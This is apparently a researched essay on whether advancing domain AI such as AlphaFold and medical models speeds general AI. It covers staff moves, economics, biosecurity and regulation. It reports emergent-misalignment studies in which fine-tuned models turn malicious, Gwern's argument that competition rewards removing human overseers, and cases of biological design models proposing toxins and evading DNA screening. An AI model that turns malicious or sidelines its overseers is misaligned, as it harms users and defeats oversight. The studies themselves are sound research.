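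All this makes it hard to separate AI that speeds up AI from other AI, as the proposed narrower pause would have to. AlphaChip is as specialised as AlphaFold, but the pause would forbid it. AlphaEvolve would belong in both groups, because it helps to design Google's AI chips and has also cut the errors of a DNA-sequencing model by 30%.

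## Where the people and the money go

Researchers carry what they know from job to job, including methods their employers never publish. Work on proteins or weather could therefore speed up general AI through its staff, or through the money it attracts, even if frontier developers never copied its designs. AlphaFold is the easiest case to check because the press reported where its team members went.

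### The break-up of the AlphaFold team

On 29 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team. The report was based on an analysis of recent job moves and conversations with insiders, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Over the previous year DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other work, and nearly a quarter of its full-time authors had left the company. The rest went to projects built around Gemini, to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, or to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Alphabet, Google's parent, spun out of DeepMind in 2021. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* calls this a sharp turn away from the strategy that made the lab famous.

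DeepMind probably broke up the AlphaFold team gradually. A DeepMind spokesperson said that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. If so, people began leaving the project within about a year of AlphaFold 3's release in May 2024. Debora Marks, whose group at Harvard did some of the work that AlphaFold built on, asked: "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" John Moult, who co-founded the CASP contest, found the break-up unsurprising because DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear endpoint and solved it.

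Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's AI for Science team, gave the Financial Times a different reason. He said DeepMind had organised its research around grand challenges with concrete goals for nine years, and now "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind is also building Gemini-powered systems that can help scientists in many fields and may eventually automate parts of their work, while competing with OpenAI and Anthropic to build general agents.

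Three AlphaFold researchers moved into general AI work. John Jumper, who led AlphaFold and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it with Demis Hassabis, joined Code Strike early in 2026, along with Jonas Adler. Google had set up that group to catch up with its rivals in AI coding. Alexander Pritzel worked on Gemini's pretraining, according to The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026). In June Jumper announced that he was moving to Anthropic, and within a week news broke that Adler and Pritzel were going too.

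None of them has explained the move in public. The Next Web points to shares in a company about to go public and to the queue for Google's own chips, which outside customers such as Anthropic were also buying. DeepMind staff gave similar reasons in Nolan (2026), *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, and also mentioned exhaustion and frustration at being behind in coding. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, doubts that money explains Jumper's decision. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper many times, thinks the scientific opportunity at Anthropic must have looked better.

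That matters for counting spillover, because Jumper may have gone back to biology. Anthropic didn't announce a job title, but its chief executive had said the company would do more in the field. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how, in under four weeks, a general-purpose research model made more than 30 open models of proteins and other molecules run about four times as fast. This is general AI speeding up domain models, whoever worked on it.

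### Did AlphaFold bring anyone new into AI?

The moves show that frontier work can pull people out of science. But AlphaFold sped up general AI this way only if it brought in people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, or if working on it taught its researchers something they couldn't have learned at a chatbot company.

John Jumper is the best candidate for someone whom AI for science brought into general AI. According to *诺奖得主、AlphaFold之父投奔Anthropic！谷歌48小时连跑俩大将* (听雨, 2026), he earned a degree in physics and mathematics and a master's in condensed-matter physics, spent three years simulating proteins at D. E. Shaw Research, and then completed a doctorate in theoretical chemistry that applied machine learning to protein folding. Demis Hassabis put him in charge of AlphaFold six months after the doctorate. DeepMind would have had little reason to hire a theoretical chemist without a protein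 project. Eight years later, Jumper was working on Gemini's ability to write code.

Adler had also worked in medicine, on neural networks that reconstruct medical scans. But Pritzel came to AlphaFold from general AI research at DeepMind, where he had co-written a well-known 2015 paper on reinforcement learning for simulated robots.

The table follows twelve authors of the AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast papers. Pritzel and Oriol Vinyals are authors of both.

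| Author | Paper | Earlier work | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Jumper | AlphaFold 2 | Protein simulation | Anthropic (2026) |
| Jonas Adler | AlphaFold 2 | Medical scans | Anthropic (2026) |
| Alexander Pritzel | Both | Reinforcement learning | Anthropic (2026) |
| Oriol Vinyals | Both | Language models and games | Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research (2026) |
| David Silver | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaGo | Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up (2026) |
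| Bernardino Romera-Paredes | AlphaFold 2 | Machine learning | Hiverge, whose AI designs algorithms (2025) |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | AlphaFold 2 | Deep learning | Runs Google DeepMind and oversees Gemini (2026) |
| Demis Hassabis | AlphaFold 2 | Games and neuroscience | Chairs Google DeepMind; chief scientist of Alphabet (2026) |
| Pushmeet Kohli | AlphaFold 2 | Computer vision | Leads AI for Science at Google DeepMind (2026) |
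| Simon Kohl | AlphaFold 2 | Medical images | Latent Labs, which designs proteins (2025) |
| Remi Lam | GraphCast | Aerospace engineering | Weather models at Google DeepMind (2025) |
| Peter Battaglia | GraphCast | Cognitive science and graph networks | Weather models at Google DeepMind (2025) |

Seven of the twelve, from Jumper down to Kavukcuoglu, now work for frontier developers or on AI that could improve AI. Five of those seven were AI researchers before they worked on proteins, so only Jumper and Adler are possible additions to the field. Four others are still in science. Hassabis is in between. He told staff that his new role would leave more time for Isomorphic Labs (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

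The sample leans towards famous people, whose moves make the news, and several of them supervised AlphaFold instead of building it. Younger authors are more likely to have entered AI through the project, but they are much harder to trace. The weather team seems to have stayed together more than the AlphaFold team. At least six of GraphCast's 18 authors also co-wrote the 2025 paper on its successor, FGN.

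A list of departures would miss the route Romera-Paredes took. After AlphaFold 2, he was the lead author on FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, and then co-founded Hiverge. In 2025, Hiverge's system cut the record in the tiny-photograph contest, where Muon first became known, from 2.6 seconds to about 2. An AlphaFold author thus ended up improving neural network training, though he had been a machine-learning researcher all along.

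A project like AlphaFold also keeps people away from general AI while it lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 of the AlphaFold paper's 34 authors would never have worked in AI without a scientific project to join, and the other 22 would have worked on general AI. If those 22 spent three years each on AlphaFold, general AI lost 66 person-years of work. If half of the 12 newcomers later moved to frontier models, those six would need 11 years to make up the loss. With these numbers, general AI would still be behind in 2026 because of the project.

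The sum counts every year equally, which favors the conclusion. A researcher at a frontier developer today has far more computing power than one had in 2019, and Jumper arrived at Code Strike with years of experience leading a team. But the coding group would have hired somebody else if Jumper had been unavailable, so the gain is only the difference between Jumper and that person. For most of the authors, that difference is probably small.

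### DeepMind's hiring since ChatGPT

Zeki Data, a British firm, has broader figures from tracking 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's finding that 13 of 29 named authors on the AlphaFold 2 paper have left DeepMind. That is 45%, about twice the Financial Times's share. The newspaper counted authors across several AlphaFold papers and put transfers to Isomorphic Labs in a separate group, while Zeki may have treated those transfers as departures. Zeki's total of 29 is also lower than the paper's 34 authors, one of whom worked at a university in Seoul.

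Of everyone who left DeepMind's research and engineering staff in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki found that specialists in machine learning for science were becoming a larger share of DeepMind's staff and language-model specialists a smaller one. Language-model specialists made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. Their number probably didn't fall, because DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026. If that ratio held all year, then for every 100 people who left, DeepMind lost about 19 language-model specialists and hired about 31.

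DeepMind was sending its best-known protein researchers to Gemini while it recruited other people for science, and both fields were growing. The AlphaFold researchers' moves therefore don't represent the whole lab.

Science may also have helped DeepMind to recruit for general AI. DeepMind made 49% of the tracked companies' research hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, and 18.6% in 2025–26. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". If AlphaFold drew some of these people to DeepMind, it helped to staff Gemini, even though they had never worked on proteins.

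This route is more plausible than the careers of the AlphaFold authors because it could involve hundreds of people, but it's hard to measure. DeepMind's share fell as it became less of a research lab, which fits the theory, but rivals were also opening offices in Europe and offering very high pay. Many recruits would have gone to another AI company if DeepMind hadn't existed. The theory is most convincing for academics who had turned down industry before but made an exception for a lab doing Nobel-level science.

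### Periodic Labs

Other researchers have left general AI for science. Liam Fedus, one of the creators of ChatGPT, later led post-training at OpenAI (the work done on a model after pretraining). In 2025 he co-founded Periodic Labs with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had led GNoME at DeepMind. The company aims to use AI to discover new materials and to test them in its own laboratory.

Fedus is also an example of science leading someone into general AI. 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) retells an interview in which he describes studying physics and joining a search for dark matter. Working out a particle's direction from raw detector readings was a machine-learning problem, and he met it again when he helped reconstruct particle tracks for CERN. In 2016 he became an intern in a Google science group, where he used neural networks to study dividing yeast cells. He then moved to Google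 Brain and co-developed the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts language model with more than a trillion parameters. By his account, though, he had already decided he had to work at a leading AI lab, so he might have reached one without the yeast project.

Periodic raised $300 million in seed funding, a start-up's first large round. The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality* names Andreessen Horowitz as the lead investor, while Bort (2025), in *Top OpenAI, Google Brain researchers set off a $300M VC frenzy*, names Felicis. NVIDIA's investment arm, Jeff Bezos and Jeff Dean also invested. Forbes later reported that Periodic was raising at least $500 million more, according to gentic.news' *Periodic Labs Hits $7.5B Valuation, Raises $500M for AI Science*.

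The company's main claim is that experiments can train a large model in a way that text can't. In mathematics, Lean can check a proof at once. Nothing comparable can check whether an alloy will crack when hot, and Fedus thinks published results are a poor substitute because two groups may get different answers from the same experiment, papers leave out most of the details, and failures seldom appear in print. He says that AlphaFold worked because biologists had spent decades collecting protein structures, and that materials science has no comparable data.

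At Periodic, a language model reasons about which materials might have a wanted property, simulations narrow down the candidates, and the laboratory makes and measures some of them. The results, including the failures, go back into training. Contrary Research compares this to the training method behind ChatGPT, with experiments in place of people's ratings. Fedus calls the experiment "our reward function for our agents". He also points out that a reward learned from people's preferences mostly captures style and intent and is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct.

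To collect data, Periodic tried having its scientists wear cameras around the laboratory, but they disliked it, so the company switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

In September 2026 Periodic released its first model, Periodic Neon, which has about a trillion parameters. It interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, which scientists use to work out how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. Periodic reports that Neon beats GPT-6 Astra on a test the company designed for this task. If so, laboratory data can make a large model better at laboratory work. Neon's results on crystals don't show whether such data would also make a model better at writing software or planning a project, which is the question that matters for spillover. Yang and colleagues found that science problems improved a small model's mathematics, but logic puzzles worked just as well.

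Experiments are also slow. A small training run with 5,000 problems and 16 attempts at each needs 80,000 marked answers. A computer can mark that many mathematics answers in an afternoon, but a laboratory that finished 500 experiments a day, a hypothetical but ambitious rate, would need 160 days. Frontier developers short of training data are more likely to generate another million checkable problems than to build furnaces. a16z, an investor in Periodic, argues that these developers' progress will stall because the best models have already exhausted the training data on the internet. If a16z is right, experimental data could become valuable to general AI, but that would take some years.

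Periodic has also hired people from frontier developers, including Alexandre Passos, who helped create OpenAI's o1 and o3. Other start-ups in the field are hiring and raising money too. In June 2024, CuspAI's $30 million was the largest seed round for a materials AI company (Fortune, 2025). By September 2025, when Periodic announced its plans, the record was $300 million. Kevin Weil, formerly OpenAI's product chief, has been seeking a valuation of at least $750 million for a new science start-up (Sunil, 2026).

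### Isomorphic Labs and Meta's protein team

Some of the AlphaFold researchers moved to Isomorphic Labs, which gave them a reason to stay in biology. The company developed AlphaFold 3 jointly with DeepMind. In January 2024 Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay Isomorphic a total of $82.5 million up front, and up to about $2.9 billion more if its work met their targets. In 2025 it raised $600 million in a round led by Thrive Capital, also a large investor in OpenAI.

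Meta closed its protein team in 2023 as it concentrated on commercial AI. The team had built the ESM protein language models, so its members knew how to train transformers at a scale that many chatbot companies hadn't reached. Several of them, including Alex Rives, founded EvoScale to continue working on proteins and raised $142 million from investors that included Amazon and NVIDIA. In November 2025 EvoScale joined Biohub, the research organisation funded by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Priscilla Chan, and Rives became its head of science.

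Meta's case weakens the idea that protein teams prepare people for frontier AI work. These researchers had the right skills and lost their jobs just as demand for people who could train language models was rising fast, but the founders still chose biology. DeepMind reassigned its researchers itself, which suggests that science teams supply people to general AI mainly when they sit inside a company that also builds it. 字母榜's *哈萨比斯过河拆桥？* (2026) argues that other large firms, such as ByteDance, are also reconsidering their science teams as competition uses up more of their money and chips.

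### How useful applications pay for a general technology

The standard account of how money from specialized uses could speed up a general technology comes from a 1995 model by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. It describes general purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. These technologies are useful in many industries, keep improving, and make it worthwhile for each industry to invent things that build on them. For instance, a better chip makes a better hearing aid possible, and sales of hearing aids help pay for the next chip.

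A simplified version has one application. Let z be the quality of the core technology and t the effort that goes into the application. Together they create value v·t·z, where v is the application's importance. The core technology's developer collects a share s of that value and earns k·z from its other customers. Improving the core costs z²/2 and improving the application costs t²/2.

The application's builder chooses the t that maximises (1 − s)·v·t·z − t²/2, which gives

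t = (1 − s)·v·z.

The core developer chooses the z that maximises k·z + s·v·t·z − z²/2, which gives

z = k + s·v·t.

Each side does more when the other does more. Putting the two together,

z = k / (1 − s(1 − s)v²).

With s = 0.3 and v = 1, the core technology ends up 27% better than it would have been without the application. With a minor application (v = 0.2), the improvement is under 1%. If the core developer collects nothing (s = 0), the application makes no difference to the core, however much good it does.

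Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also found that both sides invest too little, because neither counts the benefit to the other. A supplier can fix part of this by investing in its own customers. NVIDIA invested in Periodic and EvoScale, which need its chips. Alphabet is both a founding investor in Discovery Loop and the supplier of its computing power.

AlphaFold doesn't fit this pattern well. It uses neural networks and chips, but it doesn't use Gemini, so its success brings no customers to Gemini. It also created little demand for chips. The final training run took about 17,000 chip-hours, which would cost around $34,000 at $2 an hour, though the earlier experiments and the 200 million predicted structures took much more computing. DeepMind also gave the predictions away, which puts s close to zero. Scientific American relays reports that the decision caused friction inside Google, because AlphaFold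 brought prestige but little direct revenue.

Kohli's new strategy fits the model much better. A drug company that pays for a Gemini-powered research assistant is paying for Gemini, and every useful result makes a better Gemini more profitable. Anthropic now sells Claude Science on the same principle. The model therefore predicts more spillover from science done with general AI models than from domain-specific ones, the opposite of what someone who wants to fund cures without funding frontier AI would hope.

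In the short run, AI built for science and medicine can slow general AI. When chips are scarce, a weather model takes computing time that a language model could have used. The added demand encourages chipmakers to make more chips, but a new factory takes years to build.

### AlphaFold as an argument for general AI

Success in one field might also persuade people to fund another. DeepMind's old motto was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, and AlphaFold is the most convincing evidence for the second half. When Jumper left, Hassabis said that AlphaFold had lit the way for what AI could do in science and medicine, 听雨 reports. Hassabis has also called drug discovery the top application of AI for improving human health.

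Money that moved because of AlphaFold is harder to find. Alphabet was already funding DeepMind lavishly before AlphaFold 2 existed, and in 2019 it wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. Google's emergency push into general AI began after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, two years after AlphaFold's win at CASP14. Amodei says GPT-2 convinced him to bet on scale. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 5% on the Monday after Jumper and Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, announced their departures. But markets were falling worldwide at the time, Shazeer was the bigger loss to Gemini, and Jumper was by then working on code. AlphaFold probably made general AI more respectable, and may have helped with some recruitment and lobbying, without being the reason for any large investment.

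People on several sides have noticed a flaw in the argument. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor begin their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* by imagining a world where "vehicle" is the only word for everything from bicycles to spacecraft. People there argue about whether vehicles are environmentally friendly without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. The word "AI" causes the same confusion when people cite a protein model's record as a reason to build a bigger chatbot. Aguirre and Ralston go further and use AlphaFold as evidence that the world can have its cures without general AI. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of large language models, argued after the 2024 Nobel Prizes that AlphaFold's built-in knowledge of its subject pointed to a different path from simply scaling up neural networks. Apple's SimpleFold, a plain transformer, has since weakened Marcus's point.

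Defenders of general AI can fairly claim some credit for AlphaFold, which borrowed its attention and self-distillation from general research. But that supports the research that produced those methods before 2021 more than it supports the next frontier training run. If one of DeepMind's Gemini-powered systems found a drug that worked, that would be much better evidence for the training run.

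## Whether keeping AI to one domain limits risk

Even if work on proteins or weather never helped a frontier developer, speeding up domain AI could still be a poor way to limit harm. Some products labelled as medical are general models, and some narrow models could do great damage in their own field. Tools may also turn into agents, and a little narrow training can change a general model's behaviour on every other subject.

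### Medical products that run on general models

Some AI systems for science and medicine are built on general models that can also write a poem or fix a program, so they are not domain models. Google's Med-Gemini, from 2024, is Gemini with extra medical training. MedGemma, which hospitals and researchers can download, is a medical version of Google's open general model Gemma 3. Anthropic's Claude for Life Sciences connects Claude to laboratory software and databases of papers. Claude Science and Google's Gemini for Science also use frontier models.

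Scores on MedQA, a test in the style of the US medical licensing exam, show little difference between medical and general models. The models' developers reported these scores, except GPT-4's, which Microsoft researchers obtained by writing elaborate prompts.

| Model | Kind | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2 (2023) | Language model with medical training | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | General model | 90.2% |
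| Med-Gemini (2024) | Gemini with medical training | 91.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters (2025) | General model | 74.9% |
| MedGemma, 27 billion parameters (2025) | Gemma 3 with medical training | 87.7% |

GPT-4 beat a model trained specially for medicine, and Med-Gemini then beat GPT-4 by 0.9 percentage points, or about a dozen of the test's 1,273 questions. Medical training helped the much smaller Gemma more, with the small loss of general ability that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues measured.

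General models do less well on images and measurements. In Google's tests, a version of Med-Gemini beat the baselines on 18 of 20 tasks that involved classifying images of tissue, eyes and skin, but it only came close to models built for a single task. To predict the positions of a protein's atoms or next week's wind speeds, a language model does best by calling AlphaFold or GraphCast.

This objection defeats any policy that classifies AI by a product's name or customers, but not one that classifies it by what the model can do. An inspector can check that by asking a medical model for help with a tax return or a computer program. MedGemma will attempt either, while AlphaFold accepts only molecules. But a policy based on capabilities would classify much of what people now call medical AI as general AI.

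### Danger within one field

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an AI's skill in one dangerous field is enough for a disaster. Its main example is a malicious expert using a model that is good at biology, the kind many organisations are now building.

In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, reported that a model they used to look for drugs could also propose poisons. In under six hours on the company's own server, it generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of them, and producing a substance takes much more than knowing its molecular structure.

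In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that protein-design models could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences, but their software missed many of the altered ones. The team warned the companies before publishing and helped update the software, which then caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. A month earlier, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford had used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Sixteen of roughly 300 designs worked. This is a clear case of dual use, since such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics.

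The two main safeguards for biological models are leaving dangerous data out of training and restricting who can use the model. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the model then did very badly on them. EvoScale similarly filtered the training data for the open version of ESM3. Filtering protects less when anyone can download the weights, because other people can train the model further. Epoch AI found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological models.

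How much risk a model adds depends on who uses it. Jonas Sandbrink, who led the work on differential technology development, argued in 2023 that chatbots and biological design models pose different dangers. A chatbot explains things and answers follow-up questions, so it could bring more people up to the level of a trained biologist. A design model might let trained biologists do something nobody could do before, but it is little use to someone who can't work in a laboratory.

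Most of the published evidence is about chatbots. According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several companies added safeguards to new general models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. In one laboratory trial, 153 people with little experience attempted biology tasks, some with the AI models of mid-2025 and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group finished the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is a poor guide to how much today's models could help a novice.

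The best reassurance about design models is that a good design is only the first of many steps, which also seems to limit their benefits. Someone who wanted to do harm would still have to make what was designed, test it and produce more of it. This is less reassuring if the person works for a state with good laboratories, or if general agents learn to run those steps.

Keeping a model to one domain therefore limits the kinds of harm it can do, but not the amount, which depends heavily on the domain. The weather model GraphCast has no obvious misuse on the scale of an epidemic, but even narrow models need their own safeguards if they design proteins or genomes.

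### Do tools turn into agents?

Domain models and most of what Aguirre calls Tool AI leave the decisions to people. In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement is unstable. One of Gwern's examples of a tool is a classifier that picks out chemical structures likely to work as drugs, while doctors run the trials and decide what to give patients. An agent would act on its own conclusions. Gwern expects agents to outcompete tools for two reasons.

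The first is speed. Suppose people account for a share h of the time a process takes, and software does the rest s times as fast as before. The whole process then runs

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times as fast. If h is 0.5, it can never run more than twice as fast, however good the software gets. Gwern gives the case of a trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay. A rival firm with no overseer would beat it to every trade. As the software improves, the overseer's share of the remaining delay grows, and with it the reward for removing the overseer.

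Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to spend on a hard case. Gwern adds that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always act as a tool by only answering. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent has had enough experience to know when to do nothing.

General models have become more agentic, as Gwern predicted. Chatbots that only answered questions in 2022 now carry out long tasks by themselves. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI companies are making their models more agentic on purpose, because users want it and it makes business sense.

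AlphaFold hasn't developed that way. After three versions it still takes in a description of a molecule and returns a structure. It has little to gain by acting, because its actions wouldn't change the structure and biologists had already collected the training data. Gwern's argument about learning also relies on a very broad idea of action, which includes a network using attention to select which parts of its input to work on. By that standard AlphaFold 2 takes many actions, but all of them happen within its own calculation.

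A common reply to Gwern is that agents will exist but will get most of their intelligence from large models trained to predict fixed data, because such training turns computing power into ability very efficiently. AlphaFold fits this description well. Frontier models fit it less well than they used to, because their developers now use so much reinforcement learning.

AlphaFold's users now include AI agents. In a hypothetical example, each prediction takes 10 minutes, and a biologist then spends 30 minutes deciding what to try next. An agent that decides in one minute cuts the cycle from 40 minutes to 11, so the laboratory can test about 3.6 times as many designs in the same time. The gain comes from the agent making the biologist's decision, with no change to AlphaFold.

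Researchers have already built systems in which a general model uses specialized ones. In 2024, Kyle Swanson and colleagues at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub presented the Virtual Lab, a team of agents based on GPT-4o that designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to target newer variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents chose which programs to use, including a version of AlphaFold and one of Meta's ESM models, and wrote the code that connected them. People then made 92 of the designs in a laboratory, and two of them bound better to the newer variants.

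Gwern was right about the system as a whole but wrong about the domain model within it. The plan to speed up domain models while slowing general AI could still work, because the agent in the Virtual Lab is a general model, and the plan would hold back its successors. But agents that can call AlphaFold already exist, and each better domain model would make them more capable in biology, even if nobody trained a stronger general model.

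### Bad medical advice and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), whose results first circulated in early 2025, fine-tuned language models on programs with security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, though they typically still refused openly harmful requests. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

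Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that bad medical advice does the same. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked every copy 44 questions, fewer than a quarter of which were about health. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical.

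Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while training on the correct sets did not. A copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers in a health dataset were subtly wrong, but in a mixture of secure and insecure programs, 75% had to be insecure.

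Later work with open models found a range of rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) trained models on three kinds of bad advice and collected 1,344 answers from each model to questions outside its training subject. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed the bad advice with an equal amount of ordinary conversation.

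| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 26.8% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
| Bad financial advice | 34.5% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
| Bad advice on extreme sports | 27.3% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
| Bad career advice | about 45% | Paulo and colleagues |
| Half bad medical advice, half ordinary conversation | negligible | *Activation Oracles* |
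| Half bad financial advice, half ordinary conversation | 18% in one model, negligible in another | *Activation Oracles* |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers used different models, questions and judges. Still, the effect is large and doesn't take much data. Paulo and colleagues got the full rate from a random 5% of their examples, or about 300.

This misalignment is also fairly easy to prevent or undo. Wang's team took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on flawed programs and trained it for 35 steps on correct health advice, after which only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), correcting a quarter of the bad medical answers in the training data lowered the misalignment rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by 9 percentage points. Deleting the same share lowered it by 1.7 points, which could be chance.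 A medical dataset with some errors, mixed with plenty of ordinary conversation, is therefore unlikely to turn a chatbot malicious.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that correspond to kinds of character. The most important one is strongest on quotations from morally dubious people in the pretraining text. Strengthening it made the normal model misaligned, and weakening it improved the misaligned copies. On this account, playing a bad character is an easy way for the model to match the wrong answers, and the model then plays that character on other subjects too. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, add that a model can learn to be misaligned on one subject only, but that general misalignment fits the training examples better and is more stable.

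Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that a character explains emergent misalignment. They measured how close each test question was to the training examples in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. Closer questions tended to get more malicious answers after fine-tuning, and the correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the misalignment by about half on average.

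Neither account applies to a model trained only on proteins. ESM3 and AlphaFold were not trained on stories, so they have no villains to imitate. They also can't take as input a question about what they would do as ruler of the world, so the question has no position in their internal representation, whether near the training data or far from it. Training AlphaFold on false structures would make it predict false structures but would do no other damage.

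The experiments do matter for MedGemma, and for the language model that Seo and colleagues trained on biology databases, because both read and write prose. Anyone who fine-tunes a medical chatbot therefore has a reason beyond medical accuracy to check the answers it is trained on.

### How the EU defines a general model

A law that treats domain models and general models differently has to define one of them. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has enforced these duties with fines since August 2026. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can do a wide range of tasks competently, a definition that gives developers nothing to measure.

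Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is probably general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission made language a criterion because models can use it to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason". A model that meets the criteria may still not qualify, and a smaller model can qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law.

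The Commission also lists models that fall outside the definition, most of them at 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold:

- A model that only plays chess or video games, or only forecasts the weather or simulates physical systems, fails the test because it produces no language.
- A model that only transcribes speech passes the test, since it produces text, but the Commission excludes it anyway because it does a single job.
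- The Commission treats models that only sharpen images or write music in the same way as transcription.

None of the examples involves proteins, though the weather model is a close parallel.

This approach deals well with general models that carry a medical label. MedGemma writes text and does many other things, so it still counts as a general model. A hospital that adapts such a model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Training a model with 27 billion parameters on 500,000 question-and-answer pairs of 500 tokens each takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. If the original took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, that is less than a ten-thousandth of the limit, so the duties stay with the original developer.

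### The US order that singled out biology

By contrast, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was stricter with one kind of domain model. Developers had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order did not ban any models. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

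The order addressed danger within a field, however broad the model, so it covered a risk that the EU's definition leaves out. But compute is a rough measure of that risk. The drug-discovery model that proposed nerve agents ran on a small company's server and learned from molecules, so it would have missed the threshold on both compute and type of training data. A general model that had learned biology from textbooks and papers would have faced only the higher threshold, although most of the published evidence on help for novices is about such models.

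### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have written the strictest of the three sets of rules. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants the world to stop building towards superintelligence. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, has three bands for new training runs:

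- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need advance approval, inspectors watch the run, and only methods on an approved list are allowed.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal. For further training of models that already exist, the ban starts at 10^23.

The bands don't depend on what a model is for. However, a technical body can make exceptions for activities it considers safe, and the draft names medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The United States and China could each veto an exception. The hospital in the earlier example would be well inside the lowest band, so people could keep turning today's general models into medical ones.

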